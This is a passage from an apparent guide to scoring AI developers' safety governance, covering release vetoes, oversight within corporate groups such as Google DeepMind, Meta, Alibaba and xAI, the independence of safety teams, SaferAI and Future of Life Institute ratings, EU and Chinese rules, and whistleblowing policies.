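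Another option is to give investors a veto over model releases. A company that already needs its investors' consent for a large loan can add the release of a model above the threshold to the list of decisions that require consent. It should publish the clause, or have a lawyer confirm it to the scorer, since the rest of the agreement will stay private. Investors are independent of the executives but want a return, and some have other interests; ASML, for example, is also a customer of Mistral. Investor agreements normally end when a company lists its shares, which is Mistral's stated goal, so the veto would end then unless the company moved it into its articles of association.

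The company could also hire an outside reviewer to examine the test results before each major release. A reviewer who only gives an opinion is at level 1. If a negative opinion automatically triggers the safety lead's power to hold the release, a scorer can count the review and that power as one arrangement. The verifier of a société à mission isn't a substitute, because a check every two years is far too infrequent to cover each major release.

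Level 4 requires a record, which a small company can easily produce. An email is enough if it shows that the safety lead postponed a launch by a week against the chief executive's wishes, and includes the date and the reason.

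## AI developers inside large corporate groups

A scorer can check DeepSeek's and Mistral's articles of association to see whether anyone can overrule the chief executive. Google DeepMind (part of Google's parent, Alphabet), Meta's AI division, Alibaba Cloud and xAI all belong to larger businesses, so the relevant powers may be set out in several companies' documents or in none. Before scoring any of these four, a scorer has to decide whether to assess the laboratory, the legal subsidiary or the parent.

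### Laboratory, subsidiary or parent

The laboratory, meaning the people who train and test the models, is closest to the risk. But it is often a division, as at Meta, with no directors, charter or filings of its own.

A subsidiary has its own directors, but it may not include the whole AI laboratory. Google bought the London company DeepMind Technologies in 2014 and in 2023 merged its research with that of Google Brain, an in-house team with many of its staff in California. The London company's directors are therefore responsible for only part of Google DeepMind.

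The parent of a listed group has an elected board, committees with written charters, and published accounts. But its directors may spend nearly all their time on businesses other than AI, such as advertising, online shopping or rockets.

The Future of Life Institute mixes Google DeepMind and Google in one grade. It recorded the company structure of "Google DeepMind" but scored the whistleblowing policy of "Google", and its entry on DeepMind's track record includes a tribunal claim by a Google sales employee. Each choice is defensible, since DeepMind's staff rely on Google's policy, but the resulting C- does not describe any single organisation. A rater should at least name the entity beside each criterion.

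### Why a subsidiary's board is seldom a check

A parent that owns all of a subsidiary's shares can replace the subsidiary's directors at any time, and it often appoints its own managers and lawyers. The directors also have a legal duty to serve the parent's interests, a rule that Justice Walsh (1988) set out for Delaware's Supreme Court in *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp*. Shortly before Panhandle, an energy company, distributed the shares of its subsidiary Anadarko to its own stockholders, the two companies changed some contracts between them. Once independent, Anadarko sued Panhandle and three of its own former directors over the changes. It lost because, until the shares changed hands, the directors had to manage Anadarko only in the interests of Panhandle and its shareholders.

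Delaware's Court of Chancery took a similar view in 2006, after an insurance group went bankrupt. A trust that had taken over the subsidiary's legal claims sued the directors of both parent and subsidiary, and the court dismissed the case, according to WilmerHale's *Delaware Court of Chancery Decision Signals Greater Protection for Business Judgment* (2006). The directors of a solvent subsidiary may support the parent's strategy even if it turns out badly. American courts do not all agree, and a federal judge in Washington held in 1998 that such directors owe duties to the subsidiary itself. The disagreement matters little in practice, because the parent is normally the only shareholder who could sue. The British duty to promote the company's success for its shareholders also benefits the parent, because it is the only shareholder.

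Suppose the directors of DeepMind Technologies refused to release a profitable model that Alphabet wanted to launch. They could argue that an accident would hurt Alphabet too, and a court would probably accept that. But Alphabet could soon replace them with directors who favored the release, so the board would fail the tests of independence and durability.

A subsidiary's board can be a real check if regulation requires independent directors, or if outsiders own some of the shares or have a contractual right to appoint directors. Since 2019, for example, large British banking groups have had to put their retail business into a separate subsidiary, and at least half of that subsidiary's directors, excluding the chair, must be independent. A scorer who finds none of these conditions can spend little time on the subsidiary's board.

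### Following the release decision

Scorers can avoid most of these problems by starting from the decision to release a model:

1. Find the person or body whose approval a model needs.
2. Apply the six tests to the checks on that person or body, wherever in the group they are.
3. Take off one level if somebody higher up can release the model despite an objection without leaving a written record for the directors or an outside reviewer.

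The deduction applies only at level 2 and above, because a check at level 0 or 1 has no effective power for the parent company to override. It also applies only to overrides that push a release through, because a parent that can stop a launch the laboratory wants is an extra safeguard.

A company loses no points for overruling its safety staff if it records the decision, because someone in every company makes the final decision. Executives who must explain their reasons in writing will probably overrule safety staff less often, and the record lets others judge their decisions later. If no document requires a record, a scorer should assume there is none, since the burden of proof is on the company.

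### Google DeepMind

When DeepMind's founders sold the company in 2014, Google agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never published the members' names. The founders later tried for years to negotiate a legally independent structure, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind's leaders had told staff the month before. The founders had little bargaining power because DeepMind was making heavy losses and Alphabet had waived about £1.1 billion of its debts in 2019. Google now faces no legal barrier to changing how the laboratory is run.

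A set of internal councils remains. An earlier version of DeepMind's safety framework listed three bodies that might approve its response to a dangerous capability: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The April 2026 version assigns the release decision to "the appropriate governance function", which must first judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that it was unclear which internal body could halt deployment independently of executives. It advised DeepMind to settle who decides, appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits.

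Belonging to a corporate group does not explain all these gaps. In the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve developers scored 0% for internal audit.

If the unnamed body can hold back a model, it has authority, a mandate and the safety analysis, so the score starts at level 2. It then drops to level 1 because DeepMind has published no requirement to record overrides. A scorer who doubts the body's authority would assign level 1 directly.

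Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, has three classes of shares: Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares have ten and Class C shares have none. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B shares and together hold slightly more than half the votes. Neither is chief executive, so Alphabet's board is better placed to resist its chief executive than Meta's is. But Brin has worked on the Gemini models since 2023, and DeepMind's framework names no board committee to oversee model risk.

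### Meta

Meta is clearer about who decides. Under its April 2026 framework, the Chief AI Officer approves each release. A Director of Alignment and Risk runs the risk assessment and can ask for more tests or safeguards, but works under the Chief AI Officer. An internal governance team periodically reviews risk management. Meta's board oversees product and regulatory compliance, but the framework does not state that the board has any power over releases.

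The Director has a mandate and the test results but cannot stop the Chief AI Officer from launching a model, so Meta is at level 1, with no further deduction.

Meta could reach level 2 by giving the Director a veto. Level 3 would be much harder, because Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and controlling shareholder. He owns about 13% of Meta but has 60% of the votes, according to *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). That majority lets him elect the board, so any director who blocked a release would owe the seat to him.

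### Alibaba Cloud

The Future of Life Institute credited Alibaba with safety work at two levels, in the team that builds the Qwen models and in the group's security team. A security team outside the laboratory could be a useful check because it need not share the model team's deadlines. But Alibaba has not published a safety framework, and no public document entitles the security team to see test results or have a say in releases. Alibaba Cloud therefore gets a provisional 0 for its own arrangements, as Mistral does. The score rises to 1 if a rater counts the Chinese regulator, as it does for DeepSeek.

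Even a strong security team might lack independence if the same person runs both the division and the group. Eddie Wu became chief executive of both Alibaba Group and its cloud division in September 2023, so an objection escalated from the division to the group could reach the same person at both levels. A scorer should check who holds each post now and examine the body that chooses most of Alibaba's directors.

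### xAI

Little oversight remains at xAI, which had already dropped its benefit corporation status before SpaceX bought it in February 2026. In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI said it would designate "risk owners" to reduce the risks it identified, but it did not state who decides on a release or name an oversight body. It also left open that a model's expected benefits could outweigh a risk found in testing. The commitment to designate risk owners justifies level 1, but the score falls to 0 if SpaceX no longer follows the framework.

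Elon Musk has almost complete control of SpaceX. On the eve of its stock market listing in June 2026, AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) reported that he would be chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman, with more than 82% of the votes. According to the prospectus, SpaceX's *S-1/A*, his Class B shares let him elect a majority of the directors, and he also elects the rest as long as he holds most of the combined votes. Only Class B holders can remove him from these posts. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter in which investors concluded that he could lose his job only if he voted for his own removal.

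The founder's extra votes also have no end date. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, asked SpaceX in a letter to let them lapse within seven years unless each class of shareholders voted to keep them (CII 2026). The journalist Wang, reporting on excerpts from the filing, found provisions that send some shareholder disputes to arbitration instead of court.

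*Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that even investors who regard Musk's freedom as an advantage should worry. Its argument is about investors' interests. The simpler concern for safety is that no director who disagrees with Musk over a release can stay on the board.

SpaceX must still have an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors. In October 2026 its board also formed a special committee to consider a merger with Tesla, which Musk also runs (Dow, 2026, *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*). SpaceX can evidently set up a separate committee when Musk has a conflict of interest, and it could set one up for model risk too. If the merger goes ahead, scorers will have to read a new set of documents.

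The table leaves out regulators.

| Developer | Who approves a release | Best check inside the group | Level | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed governance body | The same body | 1 | Naming the body and recording overrides |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer | Director of Alignment and Risk | 1 | A veto for the Director |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not known | Group security team | 0 | A document giving the team test results and a veto |
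| xAI | Not known, presumably Musk | Risk owners | 1, or 0 if the framework has lapsed | A committee with test results and a power to stop releases |

xAI's lead over Alibaba Cloud depends on one old document, so a rater should not make much of it. DeepMind is closest to level 2, and might reach it simply by publishing rules that it already follows.

### When a parent's policy counts for the laboratory

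Large corporate groups have codes of conduct, hotlines, audit committees and sometimes an ombudsman, an independent person who receives complaints. A scorer can credit these to a group's AI laboratory only if their written rules explicitly mention AI safety and cover the laboratory's staff and work, and the people who handle cases understand the models or can hire someone who does.

Google's code of conduct covers all employees and the extended workforce. The Future of Life Institute gave Google's whistleblowing policy full marks for protecting reports about breaches of the safety framework and for the investigators' expertise. Those marks are based largely on Google's own survey answers, so a scorer should ask to see the policy.

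Meta deserves partial credit, with full marks for covering framework breaches and half marks for its investigators. It is developing a procedure that would send reports about AI risks to the Chief AI Officer, who approves releases.

Alibaba's code of ethics covers breaches of law and company policy and directs reports to a compliance officer, but the Institute gave it zero on all four items about AI. An engineer worried about a Qwen model could perhaps report the concern under the code, but has no assurance that the officer would treat it as reportable.

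### Checks that exist only in a group

US law requires a listed company's audit committee to set up a channel for complaints about accounting and auditing. Like its Chinese counterpart, the committee has no mandate to oversee harm from models unless the company adds one. If Meta or SpaceX gave its audit committee that mandate, the laboratory's test results and the power to stop releases, the committee could reach level 2. It could not reach level 3 while the chief executive can choose all the directors.

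Shareholder resolutions are usually advisory, and a controlling shareholder can defeat them. If every shareholder except Zuckerberg backed a resolution at Meta, it would get 40% of the votes. At SpaceX, a resolution backed by everyone except the controlling shareholder would get less than 18%. Resolutions therefore fail the authority test, but their results are still informative. If a resolution at Meta got 30% of all votes with Zuckerberg against it, three quarters of the other votes supported it. A result like that gives a scorer reason to ask the board what it did next.

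Regulators of a group's wider business can sometimes impose governance changes that shareholders cannot. After Facebook's privacy scandals, the US Federal Trade Commission's 2019 settlement required the company, now Meta, to create a board committee of independent directors on privacy. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, holds a majority of the votes but does not appoint the committee's members, and removing one takes a supermajority. An independent committee is therefore possible even when a founder controls the vote, though this one's remit is privacy.

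The regulator's remit matters just as much at SpaceX. The US aviation regulator can ground the company's rockets but has no authority over Grok, xAI's chatbot. Because the group also owns the social network X, it is subject to regulators with more relevant powers. In January 2026 Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X after people had used Grok to undress women and children in photographs. X announced restrictions within days, but several governments were pressing the company at the time, so the change cannot be attributed to Ofcom alone. Ofcom's powers cover illegal content, and would not let it demand that xAI delay a model that might help somebody build a weapon.

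On 12 November 2026 two British unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that rules on union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot at Google DeepMind. Reports put the number of staff concerned at 1,000 or 1,200. Talks about voluntary recognition had failed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report in WIRED. The company said it had acted in good faith. On 1 December Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, expected a vote soon. The unions were not yet recognised in early December.

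Google has separately let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices under a new law on workplace access (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). This access does not give a union any right to negotiate.

The DeepMind organisers want staff to be able to refuse work on certain military projects. Steinhorn reports that the company told them they may negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law largely supports the company. If the Central Arbitration Committee orders recognition, the employer must bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but bargaining over anything else requires its agreement.

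A union, like a German works council, would be independent and durable but would have no mandate to address harm from models, so it scores level 0 for now. A negotiated right to refuse a project could slow some work but would not give anyone the power to stop a launch.

Informal pressure from staff has worked before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it withdrew the promise in February 2025. The protest is good evidence that staff use informal pressure, but the outcome fails on durability because Google could reverse it without anyone else's agreement.

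### Double credit and zero credit

Two common errors are counting a group-wide policy twice and giving a laboratory no credit because its subsidiary has no board. Suppose a laboratory has a release council at level 2, but the parent's chief executive can overrule the council without a record, which lowers it to level 1. The group also has a reporting policy that names AI safety, covers the laboratory and provides expert investigators, and this policy earns 3 out of 4 on a separate criterion for reporting dangers.

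| Method | Holding back a release | Reporting a danger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each arrangement scored for what it does | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Group policy counted twice | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing counted without a subsidiary board | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scorer in the second row counted the policy as oversight of releases as well, because the parent's audit committee receives a summary of staff reports. But the committee learns only what someone chooses to report, perhaps months after a launch, and cannot stop a release. The scorer in the third row ignored a functioning council and a policy that protects the laboratory's staff.

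Scorers can catch double credit by writing the name of the supporting document beside every score. The same document can appear twice if it serves both functions. For instance, an audit committee might investigate staff reports and also have a veto over releases, in which case it should go through the six tests separately for each function.

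## How independent the safety team is

The release councils and vetoes in Google's or Meta's documents depend on test results, which usually come from employees of the company that wants to launch the model. A criterion on the safety team's independence is meant to check whether testers can reach an unwelcome conclusion and get it to someone able to act on it. A company can meet some of the conditions for this but not others, so a scorer should check each one separately.

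| Part | Question | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Does the head of safety report to someone other than the executive responsible for launches? | Organisation chart, safety framework |
| Power to delay | Does a release have to wait while the team objects? | Release procedure |
| Protection from dismissal | Who must agree before the company removes the head of safety? | Board resolution, employment contract |
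| Budget and computing | Does someone outside the product side set the team's staff and computing allowance? | Budget approval, usage records |
| Freedom to report | Can the team take results to the board, or publish them, without the product executives' approval? | Committee charter, publication policy |

A safety team's power to delay determines whether it passes the authority test. Its reporting line, protection from dismissal and budget together determine whether it passes the independence test. Freedom to report determines whether the team and the board count as one arrangement.

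AI developers document protection from dismissal less than any other part of a safety team's independence, although European banking law has a short rule they could copy. A bank may not remove its head of risk without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role, and the head of risk may go directly to that board. Paul Moore, once head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, told Parliament in 2009, after the bank had needed a rescue, that he had lost his job after warning that it was growing too fast. HBOS disputed his account.

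Computing power matters as much as money to a safety team, because the team has to run a model to test it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team researching how to control very capable AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he left in May 2024 that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. A scorer should therefore ask for records of how much computing power a team used. Meta's framework promises its Director of Alignment and Risk enough staff, money and computing power, according to the Future of Life Institute, but the Chief AI Officer, who approves releases, has to provide them.

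Disputes over publication can also end with a researcher leaving the company. In December 2020 Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take the Google employees' names off it. She left within days. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation.

Safety staff who work beside the people training a model hear about problems early and can help fix them, while a separate department may see only finished reports. A company can keep its testers close to the training team and still let the head of testing report to the board, so a scorer needn't deduct points because the two groups work closely together.

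### The three lines model

Most existing criteria for a safety team's independence come from a risk management model that banks adopted and internal auditors later spread to other industries. It divides a company into three "lines". The first line, traders and lenders, takes risks and is responsible for managing them. The second, a risk department, sets limits, monitors the business and challenges its decisions. The third, internal auditors, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

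At an AI developer, the people who train and launch models are the counterparts of traders, and the safety team is the natural counterpart of the risk department. An auditor would check, for example, whether the company ran the tests its framework requires and whether anyone changed a threshold after seeing the results.

In practice, the same safety team often builds the safeguards and judges whether they are good enough, so its members, however skilled, are assessing their own work. A scorer can check this by asking, for example, who wrote the filter that stops a chatbot from giving weapons advice and who signed the report that it was adequate.

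The three lines of defence model has a mixed record even in banking. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that it had given banks a misplaced sense of security, partly because risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the staff who brought in revenue. An organisation chart showing three lines is therefore weak evidence of independence until a scorer knows what the people in the second and third lines can do.

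### SaferAI's criteria and results

The study of twelve safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI closely follows the banking model. Its 65 weighted criteria fall under four headings, each worth a quarter of the overall score: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. The table breaks down the governance quarter.

| Part of governance | Weight | What it covers | Highest score |
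|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | Risk owners, a management risk committee, release rules, escalation | G42, 54% |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | A risk officer, an advisory committee, risk reports to the board | OpenAI, 48% |
| Audit | 20% | Internal and external auditors | G42, 58% |
| Oversight | 20% | A board committee, bodies outside the board | Anthropic, 50% |
| Culture | 10% | Leaders' commitment, training, speaking up | Anthropic, 63% |
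| Transparency | 5% | Publishing risks and governance, sharing information | Anthropic and G42, 72% |

The Future of Life Institute published a 2025 score sheet for five developers that uses the same weights. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, so a scorer who wants current figures should start there.

Governance scores ran from 7% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 49% for Anthropic, with a median of 20%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, which is 55 points above the median. That gap is the widest under any of the four headings. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from banking, nuclear power and aviation but have not done so, whereas good methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet. If that is right, developers can't use the novelty of the technology to excuse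 weak governance.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had the only formal risk committee at management level and the firmest promise of external audits. The study discloses that SaferAI, which did the scoring, helped write G42's framework, so G42's high marks partly reflect SaferAI's own advice.

Seven developers scored 0% for internal audit, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its general internal audit covers its safety framework, though it is unclear whether the auditors examine AI risks themselves. Amazon, Meta and Nvidia also employ internal auditors, but they scored 0% because their safety frameworks give those auditors no role. A company with an existing audit department could correct this fairly cheaply.

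SaferAI's governance total is a poor measure of a safety team's independence. Having an executive risk officer counts for a sixth of the "advice and challenge" score, or about 3% of the governance score and less than 1% of the overall score. None of the 65 criteria covers who can dismiss the head of safety. A better measure would use the scores for individual criteria and add the missing questions.

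The scores also depend heavily on how documents are worded. Google DeepMind scored 90% for its advisory committees on the 2025 sheet, but later scored 10% after its framework stopped naming its councils, which may have kept meeting as before.

### Safety bodies at OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and Alibaba

The levels below are for holding back a release, and each body is scored on its own.

| Body | Published role | Who can overrule it | Level |
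|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Reviews test results and recommends safeguards | OpenAI's leadership | 1 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves development and release decisions | Apparently the chief executive | 1, or 2 if both must agree |
| Z.ai's Safety Center | Works on product safety | Not known | 1 |
| Alibaba's model and security teams | No published powers | Not known | 0 |

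OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives one report on what a model can do and another on the safeguards against misuse. This keeps the group well informed, but the company's leaders can override it, so it stays at level 1 when the board is left out of the scoring.

OpenAI's employees can also see summaries of the group's test results and recommendations, within confidentiality limits, which makes it harder for leaders to reject a warning quietly. A scorer could ask OpenAI how many recommendations its leaders have rejected, since one documented case would reveal more about the group than its charter does.

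In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic was the only one of the twelve developers to score above 25% for an executive risk officer. The officer oversees the policy and its resources, approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts and receives reports of non-compliance. Staff can report the officer to a board member.

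However, the chief executive makes the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. The published description doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. If the chief executive can't proceed without the officer's approval, the officer's post has real authority and reaches level 2.

Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's scaling officer belongs with those who make decisions or those who challenge them. Anthropic's choice of Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, for the post in October 2024 adds to the doubt. A co-founder is hard to dismiss but also has a large financial stake in the company, and a chief science officer helps build the models that the scaling officer must judge. A scorer should check who holds the post now.

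Under Anthropic's policy of April 2026, directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust still receive the risk reports, but only after the chief executive and the officer have approved them. Anthropic keeps its level 2 for the board's power over releases because a board can demand information earlier. However, if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors' models pose more risk than its own, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

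Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its Safety Center has at least ten technical staff, who work on filters, online safety controls and preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). That written remit is enough for level 1. Alibaba has published less about its two teams and stays at 0. The Institute's reviewers slightly raised both companies' safety framework grades because these teams exist. The teams are evidence of effort, but neither company has published who they report to or what happens when they object to a launch.

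The Institute's risk governance sheets record no rule at any of the four companies on who may dismiss these people, so "Not known" is the right entry. The next survey could easily include this question.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it meets the AI Act's obligations for the most capable models (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Measures 8.1 to 8.3 of the Code's safety and security chapter come close to the functional wording that a scorer needs.

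Measure 8.1 requires a company to assign four responsibilities: owning the risks, supporting and monitoring their management, giving assurance that the process works, and overseeing all of this. The first three match the banks' three lines, and the fourth is the role of a bank's board. Under the Code, oversight can go to a board committee or to one or more "suitable independent bodies", which could include a trust, a foundation or a French startup's strategic committee. The Code mentions a head of internal audit only as an example of who might give assurance.

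Under Measure 8.2, the people with these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, computing power and information. Measure 8.3, on culture, gives examples of good practice that include letting staff challenge decisions about risk, not retaliating against them, and giving the people who assess risks enough independence to be objective.

The measures cover reporting lines and resources well. They do not give the safety team a veto or protect its head from dismissal, so a company could follow all three and still be at level 1.

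They are useful to a scorer mainly because of the documents they produce. A company that follows the Code must write down who holds each responsibility, in a framework it gives to the EU's AI Office. It must also explain later changes in a log and keep records of important risk decisions for at least ten years in case the AI Office asks for them. Most of this is not public. Mistral, for instance, signed the Code but has published no framework. If one of its models comes under the Act's rules on systemic risk, the AI Office should have a document naming the people responsible, and a scorer can ask Mistral for those pages.

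### Ethics committees in China

China's Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, which the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued in 2023, took effect that December. They require a company to set up an ethics committee if its AI research touches on ethically sensitive matters, though the company has some room to decide whether it does. The Future of Life Institute overlooked these measures when it told its reviewers that no binding national rule in China applied to risk governance.

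The committee must have at least seven members, including experts in the technology and in ethics or law, and some members from outside the company. Members serve for up to five years and can be reappointed. The company must provide staff and money and protect the committee's independence. Two thirds of the members at a meeting must vote for a project to approve it, and the committee can also require changes or reject the project. It reviews continuing projects, normally at least once a year.

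Some research needs a further review by outside experts. The official list has seven entries, of which three concern AI:

- models and applications able to mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk
- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health

A local authority or the ministry responsible for the industry convenes a panel of at least five experts, and members of the company's own committee may not take part. No panel is needed if the state already regulates the activity and checks its ethics. Public chatbots may well fall under this exception, because the internet regulator assesses them before launch.

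In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft measures specifically for AI. The draft would have reviewers consider issues such as fairness, transparency and whether people can keep control of a system, and would let companies send projects to outside ethics service centres. A scorer should check whether a final version has replaced the draft, and which parts of the 2023 measures it changes.

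The table tests a committee that meets the 2023 requirements and has no extra powers.

| Test | Chinese ethics committee |
|---|---|
| Authority | Yes over research projects, not clearly over the release of a finished model |
| Independence | Doubtful: the company chooses the members, though some must be outsiders |
| Mandate | Yes: risks to health, the environment and public order |
| Information | Research plans and risk assessments, no guaranteed access to final test results |
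| Durability | Yes for the committee, less so for members whose terms end |
| Evidence of use | Reports go to a government platform, refusals are rarely public |
| Level for holding back a release | 1 |

The ethics committee scores higher than a typical party committee or works council because its remit includes harm to the public. A company could raise the committee to level 2 by requiring its approval for each release and giving it the test results. For level 3, someone other than the executives would also have to choose its members.

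The committee may have more power earlier, at the training stage. Training a model is research, so a committee that is given the right projects to review could stop a dangerous one from starting. Few of the Western bodies discussed so far have a published power to do that. An index that scored control over training separately might put a Chinese ethics committee at level 2, if the company actually submits its training runs for review.

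Alibaba announced a technology ethics committee with outside advisers in September 2022. To give the committee credit, a scorer would need to know who chairs it and whether it reviews new Qwen models.

### Security officers and industry pledges

Chinese law also requires companies to appoint several kinds of security officer. Under the Cybersecurity Law, every network operator must name a person responsible for network security. The Data Security Law requires an officer and a management body at any company that handles "important data", a category the authorities define. Since January 2025, this officer has had to be a member of the company's management and has had the right to report directly to the authorities.

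Few heads of AI safety have a published right, like this officer's, to go to the authorities. But the officer's right covers the security of network data, which might include the theft of a model's weights but would not normally include what the model helps a user do. The officer is therefore at level 0 for harm from models. A company could also make the officer responsible for model safety, but the right would not automatically extend to that role.

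Industry pledges are less demanding. According to Zhang and colleagues, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. The signatories promise to name a leader responsible for AI safety and security and to set up specialist teams. The commitments that the Future of Life Institute quotes do not specify what the leader may decide or whom the teams report to.

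A signature alone adds no points on the functional scale, but a scorer can use it to ask the company who the leader is and what the remit is. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, without publishing the results, so somebody there presumably does this work. A document naming that person and setting out the remit would raise the score for DeepSeek's own arrangements from 0 to 1.

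### When a company is too small for a separate team

A developer with twenty employees can't have separate builders, safety staff and auditors. Outside testers can do some of the work that a larger company would do itself. They can bring knowledge of biology or computer security that the company lacks, repeat its tests and give a second opinion on its safeguards. A company can get full marks on some of SaferAI's criteria if third parties carry out thorough evaluations in its place.

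External evaluators are not always independent of the developer. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that payments from the developer limited the independence of external testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed included a promise to let external evaluators write their reports without interference. A government institute can avoid relying on developers' fees, but it chooses which models to test and may not have time for a small company's.

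A short contract can deal with most of this. It should require the company to pay the tester whatever the findings, and let the tester publish them after removing details that would help an attacker. The tester also needs enough time and a version of the model without its usual refusals, because testers learn little about what a model could do when it declines to answer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has separate headings for choosing external reviewers, their timing and access, and the contents of their review. A small company could use these headings as a checklist.

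Outside audits of a developer's procedures cannot replace tests of a particular model before its launch. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed its own policy, but the reviewers do not judge whether the resulting risks were acceptable. Illinois's SB 315 similarly requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law.

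Company staff have to do some of the safety work themselves. Employees may use a model for weeks before outsiders see it, and OpenAI disclosed that some external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. An outside tester is unlikely to notice odd behaviour during training, or to be monitoring the model when users find a new way round its safeguards a month after release. Outside testers also can't delay a launch unless the company has agreed to wait.

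Outside testing alone therefore stays at level 1, and a small company still needs a safety lead who can hold the release. That person can have other duties, as long as launching the model isn't one of them.

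## Whistleblower policies and the law behind them in the United States and Europe

A safety lead can delay a release only if the company has given them that power. Employees who see a danger but lack that power have to tell someone who can act, such as a director, a regulator or, as a last resort, a journalist. The whistleblowing criteria are meant to assess whether they could do so without losing their job, their shares or their right to stay in the country. That depends on both the company's policy and the law where they work, but the *AI Safety Index* scores only the policy.

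*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, cites a finding that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Ganz and Koch expect insiders to matter even more in AI, because few people outside the companies understand the technology or how the companies work.

### The 29-item analysis

The Future of Life Institute's staff score each company's "whistleblowing policy quality" from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items. They took most of the items from an international standard for whistleblowing systems (ISO 37002), guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and the European Union's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive, and added some about AI. They base the scores on the company's policies, codes of conduct, safety framework and survey answers. An item gets 0 if they find no information about it.

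The items fall into five groups. A company's overall score is the average of its five group averages.

| Group | Items | Examples | Effect on the overall score of raising one item from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, access and coverage | 8 | Who may report, anonymous reporting, a route for complaints about executives | 0.25 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | Confidentiality, exceptions to non-disparagement agreements, disclosure to the press | 0.29 |
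| Investigation | 5 | Impartial recipient, acknowledgement in seven days, feedback in three months | 0.40 |
| System governance | 5 | Training, data retention, outside certification | 0.40 |
| AI-specific provisions | 4 | Reports about breaches of the safety framework or misleading statements to regulators | 0.50 |

The values in the last column result from averaging groups of different sizes, which gives a rule on how long to store old reports more weight than keeping the whistleblower's name secret. Few whistleblowers would agree with that ranking. A rater can avoid the problem by choosing the weights deliberately.

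In July 2026, Anthropic scored 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. xAI followed with 1.0, Alibaba and Mistral with 0.5, and Z.ai and DeepSeek with 0.0. All the companies did badly on system governance, where only Meta got any marks, for training its staff. No company committed to monitoring for retaliation for a year after an investigation ends.

These scores depend heavily on what companies disclose. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic's covers breaches of its safety policy, while its general whistleblowing policy remains internal. Meta's score rose from 2.2 in December 2025 to 4.7 in July 2026, after it answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time. Its average for the AI-specific items rose from 0 to 8, although it was still developing its procedure for reports about AI risks. Google told the Institute that nothing had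 changed since the previous year, and xAI did not answer in 2026, so both scores still rest largely on the companies' answers to the 2025 survey.

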